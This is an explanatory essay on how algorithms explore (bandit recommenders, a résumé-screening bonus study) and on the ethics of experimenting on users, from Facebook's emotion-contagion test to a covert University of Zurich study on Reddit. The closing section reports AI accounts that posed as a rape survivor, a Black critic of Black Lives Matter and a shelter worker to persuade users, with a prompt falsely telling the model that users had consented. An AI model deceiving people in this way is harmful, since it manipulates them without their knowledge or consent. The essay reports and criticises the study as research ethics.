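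Bahar and colleagues prove that with enough users, this algorithm does about as well as any other that respects the average guarantee. They also give an incentive-compatible version, which divides users into groups and hides one randomly chosen explorer in each. The person who draws option 3 still gets advice that is, by the system's estimate, worse than the default, which the strict guarantee would forbid.

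The guarantees can greatly reduce payoffs. Among deliberately unfavourable examples with ten options and payoffs from 0 to 10, unrestricted exploration eventually earns more than six times as much as the average guarantee allows in some, and the average guarantee earns more than twice as much as the strict one in others. If the alternatives are equally likely to have any payoff from 0 to the maximum, and the default looks only slightly better, unrestricted exploration earns at most 8/7 as much as the average guarantee. Bahar and colleagues accept that relaxing the full fiduciary duty may be impossible in banking or health care.

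### Paying people to explore

An operator could instead tell people that it is exploring and pay them to take part. Suppose option 1 has yielded 0.8 and the system publishes the result. The second person would then need a payment of at least 0.4 to try option 2. The payment is necessary 60% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.24. Each later person gains 0.048 on average, so the gains of the next five people equal the cost.

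Payment can also be combined with concealment. If the system hides the first result and always recommends option 2 to the second person, the recommendation reveals nothing about that result. The second person then expects 0.48 from option 1 and 0.4 from option 2, so they accept a payment of 0.08 to try option 2. The operator's expected cost is a third of what it would be if the first result were shown, but when option 1 yielded 0.8, the second person receives 0.08 for giving up an expected 0.4. Kremer and colleagues consider this kind of payment and conclude that a planner with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second person, because early exploration helps everyone who follows.

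Mansour and colleagues point out two drawbacks of payment. It can distort the data, since money for joining a medical trial may appeal more to poorer patients and discounts attract customers who care most about price. It may also fail to make up for a bad result, especially if a treatment harms the patient. But unlike hidden exploration, which works only if people don't know what they are giving up, open payment lets them know before they agree.

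## Résumé screening with a bonus for uncertain candidates

In most of the cases so far, the person who receives the advice also takes the risk of following it. A résumé-screening tool instead advises an employer about other people. It ranks job applicants, the employer interviews some of them, and the results help the tool rank the next ones. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) asked what would happen if such a tool gave extra credit to applicants it had little information about. The study came out as a working paper in 2020 and in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026.

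The study used 88,666 applications that a large US company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in business and data analysis. The company's recruiters reject about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, yet about 90% of interviews still do not lead to a hire. Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of the applications and got under 5% of the jobs.

### Selective labels

To predict who would succeed at interview, a tool needs data on past applicants whose results, called labels, are known. Only applicants whom recruiters chose to interview have labels, which is known as the *selective labels* problem. If recruiters rarely interviewed theatre graduates, for example, the tool has little data on them.

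Some tools deal with the missing outcomes of applicants who weren't interviewed by predicting the recruiter's decision, or by counting all of those applicants as failures. Both methods treat a recruiter's rejection as proof that the applicant was weak. Li and colleagues trained their algorithms only on people who had interviews, and counted an applicant as a success if they received and accepted an offer. This is the firm's own standard, so it includes any bias among its interviewers.

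### Recruiters and two algorithms

The study compares the recruiters' actual choices with those of two algorithms. Both algorithms started with the results of 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each then chose 2,275 of the 39,947 people who applied in 2018 and early 2019, as many as the recruiters had chosen.

The first algorithm uses *supervised learning* (learning from labelled examples) to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, and picks those with the highest. It is only moderately accurate. Given one interviewee whom the firm hired and one whom it did not, the algorithm ranks the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

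The second is an upper confidence bound algorithm, much like the one that chose articles for Yahoo. Its score for an applicant is

estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the applicant, x̄ is the average of such lists, and V is a matrix summarising how much past interviewees varied on each number. The bonus is large for an applicant who differs from the average in ways that few past interviewees did.

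Suppose the only relevant trait is a theatre degree, which 50 of 2,500 past interviewees had. The bonus is 0.27 for a theatre graduate and 0.006 for anyone else. A theatre graduate with an estimated 5% chance of being hired scores 0.32, while another applicant with a 20% chance scores 0.21, so the theatre graduate gets the interview. If the firm keeps hiring only 5% of the theatre graduates it interviews, the algorithm will choose about 94 more of them before the other kind of applicant scores higher. The firm would make about 14 fewer hires from those interviews than if it had interviewed applicants with a 20% chance.

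The real algorithm used many traits at once, including education, work history, race, ethnicity and gender. Both algorithms added new results to their data after every 100 applicants.

### Who would have got the interviews

| | All applicants | Recruiters | Supervised learning | With exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
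| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, if interviewed | – | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters on estimated hires. This gain came from better prediction, since supervised learning achieved it without an exploration bonus. Compared with the recruiters, supervised learning more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the algorithm with the bonus more than doubled it. Adding the bonus lowered the hiring rate by an estimated five percentage points.

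Li and colleagues also ran the exploring algorithm without information on race, ethnicity or gender. This lowered the Black and Hispanic share to 14.1%, so about two-thirds of the increase over the recruiters' choices had depended on that information. The Asian share rose to 63.3%. Asian applicants are very common in these data, but their education and work histories are less common, which made them look more distinctive once the algorithm could not use race. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. US discrimination law focuses on whether employers treat applicants differently by race, so the version with the largest effect on diversity also carries the most legal risk.

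When a quota required supervised learning to match the make-up of the applicant pool, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think this is because the quota required roughly one Black or Hispanic interviewee in every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong that batch was. The exploring algorithm could choose several such applicants from one batch and none from the next.

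### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The demographic figures are simple counts, but the hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates because they cover many people who never had an interview. Li and colleagues calculated these rates by *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives more weight to the results of interviewed people whom recruiters were unlikely to choose.

Suppose an algorithm selects 100 applicants. Fifty have familiar backgrounds, and recruiters interviewed five of them. The other fifty have unusual backgrounds, and recruiters interviewed one. In the estimate, each of the five represents ten people, and the one represents fifty. If the firm hired two of the five but not the unusual candidate, the estimated hiring rate is 20%. If it also hired that candidate, the estimate is 70%. The estimate is therefore least certain for the kinds of applicants that the algorithm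 selects but recruiters rarely interview. In the real data, everyone the algorithms selected had some estimated chance of an interview, and these chances did not cluster near zero. This limits the problem but does not remove it.

The method also assumes that recruiters did not choose people for good qualities missing from the data. This is plausible because the recruiters and the algorithms had nearly the same standardised information. But recruiters could see, for example, which university someone had attended, while the algorithms had only its rank and region.

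The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed a test of this assumption. Some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the few applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than the many chosen by lenient ones. They did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. But this result is an average over all applicants. Recruiters might still have interviewed only unusually strong members of a small group, in which case the algorithms would overrate the rest of that group.

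Two other comparisons avoid the weighting. The first uses only interviewed applicants. Li and colleagues modeled the recruiters' preferences and compared the model's top half of interviewees with the exploring algorithm's top half. The firm hired 16.6% of those who were only in the algorithm's half and 6.3% of those who were only in the recruiter model's half.

The second looks at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those the exploring algorithm scored above average and 6.3% of the rest. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the near-tripling in the main estimate, though comparing the upper and lower halves should give a smaller gap than picking the top few percent.

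So there is good evidence that the algorithms would have chosen better than the recruiters, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Did the exploration teach anything?

Li and colleagues found no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months. The estimated hiring rate under supervised learning seemed to decline until the two algorithms were about equal, but the difference between them was never statistically significant.

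The algorithms could learn only from interviews that had happened. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got five results. Its uncertainty therefore stayed high, and so did its bonuses. In live use the bonuses would shrink faster, so the share of interviews going to unfamiliar candidates might fall sooner than it did in the study.

To see how the algorithms would respond to a large change, the researchers gradually raised the simulated success rate of Black applicants until the firm would hire every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than supervised learning, because it was already choosing more Black applicants. Supervised learning eventually caught up. In simulations where a minority group's success rate fell, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected from that group,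 which a quota would not allow.

### Who pays and who gains

Interviews take skilled employees away from other work. At the estimated rates, making 200 hires would take 2,000 interviews with the recruiters' choices, 625 with supervised learning and about 740 with the exploration bonus. Exploration would therefore require about 115 more interviews than supervised learning, but still far fewer than the firm needs now.

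The number of interviews is fixed, so other applicants lose out too, and those who lose an interview would not know why. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the exploring algorithm gives about 340 more interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants and about 320 fewer to Asian applicants. White applicants lose fewer than 20.

The study used old records, so it didn't affect anyone's prospects and there were no applicants to inform. A firm using such a tool would have to decide whether to tell applicants that it grants some interviews partly to gather data.

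### Choosing someone for being informative

Interviewing people for what the firm can learn from them may seem wrong. The theatre graduate in the example prepares for an interview that she has a 95% chance of failing. Her result will also affect how the tool scores other theatre graduates, who may lose their chance too if she does badly.

But she is better off than the back-pain patient who gets an untried remedy in place of a good one. She applied for the job and would otherwise have been rejected, so exploration gives her a 5% chance instead of none. The loss falls on the applicant she displaces, who had a 20% chance.

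The study also gives some evidence on whether the bonus favours weak candidates. Among interviewees, the firm hired 10.7% of those whom only the exploring algorithm placed in its top half, and 8.2% of those whom only supervised learning did. The estimates for all applicants favour supervised learning instead, at 32% against 27% for the exploring algorithm. Neither comparison suggests that the bonus would lead the firm to fill its interviews with candidates who had no chance of being hired.

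Extra interviews can also benefit the applicants who get them. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for multi-stage interviews that gives additional reviews or interviews to applicants who are close to the cut-off and whose quality is uncertain. The aim is to judge those applicants more accurately, not to learn about others with similar résumés. In simulations with real data from PhD admissions, the method chose better candidates than the existing process at the same cost, or similar candidates at a lower cost.

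### How exploitation repeats old exclusions

The main reply to the objection is that a tool that never explores is also unfair to people it rejects because earlier recruiters rejected others like them. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that this can happen without prejudice. In its model, firms share data on past hires and each hires the applicant with the highest predicted skill. The groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn how to interpret each group's qualifications. If the first few minority workers happen to do badly, firms stop hiring from that group and never discover their mistake.

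With groups of equal size, the variety among applicants is enough to correct such errors, and regret over N hires grows at most in proportion to √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. With unequal groups, regret can grow in proportion to N, in which case the average loss per hire never disappears. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing the hiring of people about whom firms are uncertain until there are enough data. Their argument supports this temporary exploration but not a permanent preference. They are less sure about requiring firms to interview at least one minority finalist for each job, because this can take places from skilled majority applicants.

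Language models can create such divisions even when the groups don't differ. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models fill 40 job vacancies in a fictional city, choosing each time among applicants from four invented groups. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or job. They measured how concentrated each group was in one of four types of job, from 0 (spread evenly) to 2 (always the same type). Random choices scored 0.25, human players 0.84 and the leading models of the time 1.39 on average. Different groups got the good jobs in different runs, which suggests that the models were reacting to early successes more than to associations from their training.

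Since all the groups were equally good, sorting them this way did not reduce the number of successful hires, so rewarding success alone did not discourage it. Asking the models to value diversity as well as success reduced the sorting most reliably.

The problem may be worse if many employers use similar models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies use AI for hiring, and warns that shared biases could exclude the same people across the whole labour market. No employer would then have the interview results that might correct the error.

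### Towards a live trial

Li and colleagues write that the ideal test would assign screening methods at random. Such trials are practical in recruitment. For example, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to different interview formats and compared human and AI assessments. But no employer appears to have published a live trial of screening with an exploration bonus.

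The closest study is *Can exploratory algorithms reduce discrimination in hiring?*, a laboratory-style experiment that Baumann and Kübler registered in 2025. Participants act as managers and hire men or women to answer a sports quiz, which is designed so that men do no better than women on average. The managers get advice from an exploring algorithm, advice from an exploiting one, or no advice. The researchers planned to start with a pilot of 120 people and finish by August 2026. The registration contains no results.

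It also measures whether managers follow the advice, which a simulation on old records cannot do. They may not follow it. TU Dresden's *New Publication in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people received advice from algorithms that favoured either exploration or exploitation. People were more likely to follow the exploiting algorithm, possibly because its consistency made it seem competent, even though the exploring algorithm's advice was good for them. A recruiter who overrules a tool's unfamiliar choices would leave the same gaps in the firm's data.

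## Facebook's emotion experiment and the reach of ethics review

An employer that grants interviews partly to gather data has to decide whether to tell the applicants. Facebook faced a similar decision in 2012, when it ran an experiment on hundreds of thousands of users without telling them. It changed which of their friends' posts they saw, to find out how this affected what they wrote. The experiment used fixed random groups instead of a bandit algorithm, but it started a long argument about who should approve experiments on a platform's users.

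### One week in January 2012

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report an experiment on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time. Laboratory studies had found that people catch emotions from those they meet. The researchers tested whether this also happens through written posts, without direct contact.

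Facebook's News Feed shows only some of what a person's friends post, because there is usually too much to show. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook also withheld some posts with positive words from one group of users and some with negative words from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. The posts remained visible on the friends' own pages, and the experiment did not affect direct messages.

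A program counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts shortened the feed more than hiding a tenth of the negative ones. Each group therefore had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. For example, the right control for someone who lost 10% of positive posts was someone who lost 4.68% of all posts.

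The researchers then measured the percentage of positive and negative words in what people posted themselves that week.

| Posts withheld | Change in share of positive words | Change in share of negative words | Change in total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points | −3.3% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | −0.3% |

The largest changes in emotional wording were about 0.02 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the group shown fewer positive posts would have a lower share of positive words than a randomly chosen person from its control group roughly 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the experiment had no effect. People who posted during the week wrote an average of about 200 words, so withholding positive posts removed roughly one positive word for every five people. The drop in how much they wrote was easier to see.

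Kramer and colleagues reply that small effects add up on a platform as large as Facebook. They estimate that in early 2013, even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

It is less clear that anyone's mood changed. The researchers counted positive and negative words, so a post about "not a good day" would register as containing a positive word. People might also copy their friends' tone without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that copying can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But nobody asked the users how they felt, and the small average effect could include a few people who reacted much more strongly.

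### Who reviewed the experiment

Facebook ran the test and collected the data. Kramer later referred to Facebook's "internal review practices", according to Retraction Watch, a website that covers scientific corrections and retractions. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal *PNAS*, could say only that Facebook seemed to have reviewed the work "in some unspecified way".

Cornell has an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve certain research on people before it starts. When the authors submitted the paper, they told *PNAS* that the board had found that the project fell outside Cornell's programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Cornell later confirmed this. The board had not approved the experiment, because it had decided that its approval was not needed. Fiske, however, understood the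 authors' letter to mean that Cornell had approved the use of a "pre-existing dataset".

The paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with performing it and analysing the data. It doesn't date these contributions, so the Cornell researchers may or may not have been involved before Facebook changed anyone's feed. But their design credit makes "pre-existing dataset" a doubtful description of their part in the work.

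About a month after the paper appeared online, the journal's editor-in-chief warned readers about it in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma explained that *PNAS* requires authors to follow the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data, and the rule did not stop the authors from using the data afterwards. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

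Facebook had no legal duty to seek outside review, Cornell's board treated the experiment as Facebook's, and the journal relied on Cornell's decision. As a result, no independent committee weighed the risks to users before the week-long experiment began.

### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule, 45 CFR 46, applies to research on people that US federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities follow the same standards for their other research. It defines *research* as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It defines a *human subject* as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

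Facebook's experiment appears to fit both definitions. It altered people's feeds to learn how emotions spread in general, and the results were published in a scientific journal. It was outside the rule because of who ran it and who paid for it. Many company tests are also outside the rule because they aren't meant to add to general knowledge. A shop that tests two colours for its "buy" button, for example, wants to sell more. The same distinction applies in hospitals. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, note that trials of safety checklists often count as "quality improvement", which needs neither IRB review nor consent under the federal rules.

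University researchers can also stay outside the consent requirements by letting a platform run the experiment. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries* (2024), researchers tested advertisements in six countries through Meta's testing system. The IRB at the University of Texas at Austin declared the study exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent, because Meta handled every interaction and gave them only aggregate figures.

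Even for research that the rule covers, an IRB can waive consent if the study meets these conditions:

- The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
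- Where appropriate, the researchers give the subjects relevant information afterwards.

Facebook's experiment might have qualified for a waiver of informed consent, because telling people that their feeds were missing happy posts would have changed how they reacted, and the average effect was tiny. But an IRB would have had to judge the risk beforehand, when the hypothesis was that hiding happy posts would make people express less happiness. The IRB could also have asked Facebook to exclude vulnerable users and to tell the other participants about the experiment once the week was over.

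### The case for consent and review

In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2015) argues that Facebook should have had both ethics review and consent. He also discusses a test in which the dating site OkCupid recommended some people to each other as compatible although its algorithm rated them a poor match. He is most worried about "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids review and consent by handing enough of the work to a company that needs neither.

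Kramer and colleagues wrote that users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Grimmelmann rejects this, according to AcaWiki's summary of his article, because agreeing to general terms gave users no chance to opt out of the experiment. He also objects that Facebook included minors without telling their parents and never told participants afterwards that they had taken part. He would extend the Common Rule to companies' research on social media users, with review boards inside the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could also treat secret experiments as a deceptive trade practice.

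Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry also argued that the experiments were already illegal in one state. They wrote to Maryland's attorney general about a 2002 law that, as MediaPost reported, they took to require researchers to describe their experiments, disclose the risks and let people opt out. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*

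The technology site Techdirt replied in *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* that this reading of the law would make basic product changes legally risky in every industry. This is a serious problem for any broad consent rule. A platform that introduces a new feed order for everyone and watches what happens is also experimenting on its users, only less carefully than one that compares two orders.

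### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer bases her defence of such tests on that comparison. Her *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* describes a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement and thinks it might help to tell them how much their colleagues save. She could send everyone a new letter with this information on a hunch, and few people would object. She could also send the new letter to half of them and the old letter to the rest. Meyer uses the term *A/B illusion* for the view that the second plan is more suspect than the first when both letters are acceptable.

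Suppose there are 1,000 employees and the new letter makes people save less. If everyone gets it, all 1,000 are worse off, and without a comparison group the company may never know why. If half get it, 500 are worse off for one year and the company learns which letter to send next time. The employees don't choose their letter under either plan, so the test takes no decision away from them.

Hunches like this are sometimes wrong. Meyer and colleagues describe a test in which the publisher Pearson added encouraging messages to its educational software for some students. Students who did not see the messages attempted more problems than those who did. The public criticised Pearson for experimenting, but would probably not have complained if it had given the messages to every student.

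Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests meant to find out how a practice affects the people subject to it. She says researchers should choose participants at random from the group that will benefit from the answer, and go without consent only if asking for it would spoil the results. In response to the op-ed, the law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that companies sometimes experiment to get more money out of their users. Meyer agrees that her defence does not cover those tests.

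How well Meyer's argument applies to Facebook's experiment is debatable. Some earlier studies suggested that friends' happy posts lift people's mood, while others suggested that they make people feel worse about their own lives. Meyer argues that a company with such conflicting evidence about its product would be shirking its responsibility if it didn't investigate. The News Feed has to omit some posts anyway, and there was no particular reason to assume that either the old selection or a slightly different one was safe. But the argument works only if both options are acceptable. Deliberately hiding friends' happy posts from everyone would be hard to defend as a policy, and so would misreporting matches, as OkCupid did.

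### Review inside the company

Meyer and Grimmelmann disagree more about consent than about review. Meyer wrote that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought IRB review voluntarily and told users about the experiment afterwards. She argues that if researchers won't ask people whether they accept a risk, someone with less at stake in the study should check that the risk is small and worth taking.

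In October 2014, Facebook announced new guidelines for its researchers and a panel to review certain studies before they began. Those studies included research on sensitive matters such as emotions, research on particular groups of people, and collaborations with academics. The panel consisted of Facebook's own senior researchers and staff from teams such as engineering, law and privacy.

The Common Rule requires an IRB to include at least one member from outside the institution and at least one who is not a scientist. Meyer considers this a significant advantage over a board of only company insiders, though in practice one person often fills both roles and may have little influence. She also warns that IRBs block some valuable studies, approve some bad ones and rarely check whether researchers follow the approved plan. A later covert study of AI persuasion on Reddit caused an outcry even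 though a university ethics committee had reviewed it.

The criticism may also have made companies more secretive. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports the argument that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* that company tests occasionally go through an internal review but rarely through an ethics review.

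### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer and colleagues tested for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each person read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges received an average rating of 3.93, and displaying them on posters received 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one method or the other received 2.74. Health professionals reacted similarly.

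People's explanations were inconsistent in the way Meyer had predicted. In four of the experiments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that the patients had not consented or been told about it. Under 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although those patients had not consented either. Another 24% of those who read about a test objected to "playing with lives" or to experimenting in general, compared with one of the 791 people who read about a single policy.

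Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) gave a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The results of one of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, about retirement plans, fit this explanation well. About 19.4% objected to each policy and 36.8% to the test, close to the 38.8% expected if nobody objected to both policies.

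Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared each experiment with the policy that a person liked less. They had to estimate ratings of the less-liked policy by pairing answers from different people, because Meyer and colleagues had asked each person about only one decision. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. For the other two, they argued that describing a test gave people extra reasons to object, such as a doctor who seemed unsure how to treat patients. In their own six studies, reported in *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019), people accepted experiments whenever they accepted all the policies in them, even if the experiment involved deception or lacked consent.

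Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test, so estimates were no longer needed (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, 2020).

| Scenario | Average rating of the policy each person liked less | Average rating of the test | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
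| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the test below even the policy they liked less. Overall, 24% called the test inappropriate while objecting to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But 37% ranked the test as the best of the three choices. A majority preferred the test in the walk-in clinic scenario, where patients get whichever drug the available doctor happens to prescribe, so treatment is haphazard with or without a test.

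The effect also depends on how researchers ask. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis reproduced it in 2023 with the original method, but concluded from six modified versions that it does not generalise. They changed the wording slightly, expanded the set-up and included more countries (Aarhus BSS, *Researchers dismantle research bomb*). Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that too many things had changed at once to tell which one mattered, and that the effect still appeared on some measures.

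The evidence supports a modest version of Meyer's claim. Some people object to an experiment comparing two policies even though they would accept either policy on its own, while others prefer a test. The surveys can't show whether Facebook treated its users properly, because they mostly describe choices between two well-meant policies and because they measure approval. People may approve of an improper experiment or object to a proper one.

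### When an algorithm assigns the treatments

Facebook's experiment would have been easy to put before an IRB because it had two treatments, fixed odds for each user and an end date. Bandit algorithms make each of these harder to specify in advance. Bird and colleagues called experimentation by such algorithms *autonomous experimentation* in 2016 and argued that its particular risks had received too little attention compared with the controversy over Facebook. In slides for a talk on the paper, they apply three established principles of research ethics to it: respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising their risk, and justice means distributing that risk fairly.

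Respect for persons usually involves telling people what might happen to them. In a fixed trial, a consent form can give everyone the same odds of each treatment. With Thompson sampling, the odds depend on what happened to earlier people. In the back-pain example, where remedy A works 60% of the time and remedy B is untried, they would change like this:

| Results of B so far | Chance that the next person gets B |
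|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One failure | 16% |
| Three failures | 2.6% |
| One success | 64% |
| Three successes | 87% |

No single figure describes the risk for everyone who joins, so the consent form could instead explain the method or give each person the current odds. Meyer would require the company to tell people what it learned from them, but a company can leave such a system running indefinitely, with no natural moment to do so.

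The list of treatments may also change. Yahoo's editors replaced articles every hour, and Roblox's game developers could add new thumbnails at any time. A committee that approved the system at the start would not have seen most of what it later showed people. This hardly matters for thumbnails, but if a health adviser could add new remedies to its own list, someone would need to check each one.

Beneficence can count in favour of the algorithm. Suppose B in fact works only 30% of the time. A fixed trial that gives B to 500 people produces 150 fewer successes on average than giving them A. An algorithm that stops after 50 people because of the poor results produces 15 fewer. An IRB that insisted on a fixed plan because it is easier to review could therefore expose more people to the worse remedy.

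Justice is harder to assess, because an algorithm that learns separately about different groups spreads the burden of experimentation unevenly. If it needs 100 trials of B in each group, and one group has 10,000 members and the other has 500, it experiments on 1% of the first group and 20% of the second. Facebook's random assignment did not create this imbalance. Leaving the smaller group out would avoid it, but its members would then get advice based on other people's results, which may not apply to them. The fairest arrangement depends on how much the 100 people in the smaller group's trials lose and how much its other 400 members gain.

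Meyer's argument about the A/B illusion also defends exploration less well than it defends an ordinary A/B test, because it concerns two options when nobody has good reason to prefer either. An exploring algorithm's estimates often favour A, and it may recommend B anyway. At the start there is a 40% chance that B is the better remedy, so trying it is reasonable if the person agrees. After three failures that chance is 2.6%. Thompson sampling then rarely recommends B, but a system with a large enough learning reward would continue to do so, and the people who got B could fairly say that the adviser had evidence against it.

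An IRB can still review such a system by approving limits on the algorithm, such as a list of permitted options, a maximum expected loss for any one person and a rule for stopping an option that does badly. Polonioli and colleagues suggest adding "ethical guardrails" to the measures that companies already monitor during tests. One such guardrail could compare results between groups, so that staff notice if one group bears most of the losses from the experimentation. Some researchers already combine an adaptive algorithm with prior approval and informed consent, as in the trial of a toothbrushing app.

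## The secret AI persuasion study on Reddit and the rules on testing AI on people

University of Zurich researchers submitted their study of AI persuasion on Reddit to an ethics committee in advance, unlike Facebook with its emotion experiment. The committee advised them to tell participants as much as possible, but they told participants nothing until the study was over. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on the forum r/ChangeMyView and see how often those people changed their minds.

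### How the accounts worked

Members of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". In an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers describe how they produced their replies:

1. A language model rejected posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and the system randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three types of reply.
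2. For the personalised type, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
3. The system generated 16 possible replies, and a model chose one in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for step 2, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

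Many replies used invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder put the total at 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a past trauma.

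| Type of reply | What the model had besides the post | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |
| Generic AI | Nothing | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised AI | Guesses about the author | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned AI | Training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |

The AI figures come from 478 posts, because the researchers left out the 55% of posts that later disappeared from the forum. Profiling people made little or no difference, since the gap between the personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error.

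The gap between AI and human comments is much larger but harder to interpret. The AI could pose as whoever suited the argument, while most human commenters presumably had only their own experiences to draw on. The researchers did not randomise the use of invented identities, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from skill in arguing and how much from lying.

### What the ethics committee advised

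In April 2024, the researchers asked their faculty's ethics committee to review a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

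A moderator told Retraction Watch that the researchers' accounts broke both the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and Reddit's ban on deceptive impersonation (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025). The researchers wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, but the university said the committee's opinions were recommendations with no legal force. A US institutional review board, by contrast, can stop research under its authority.

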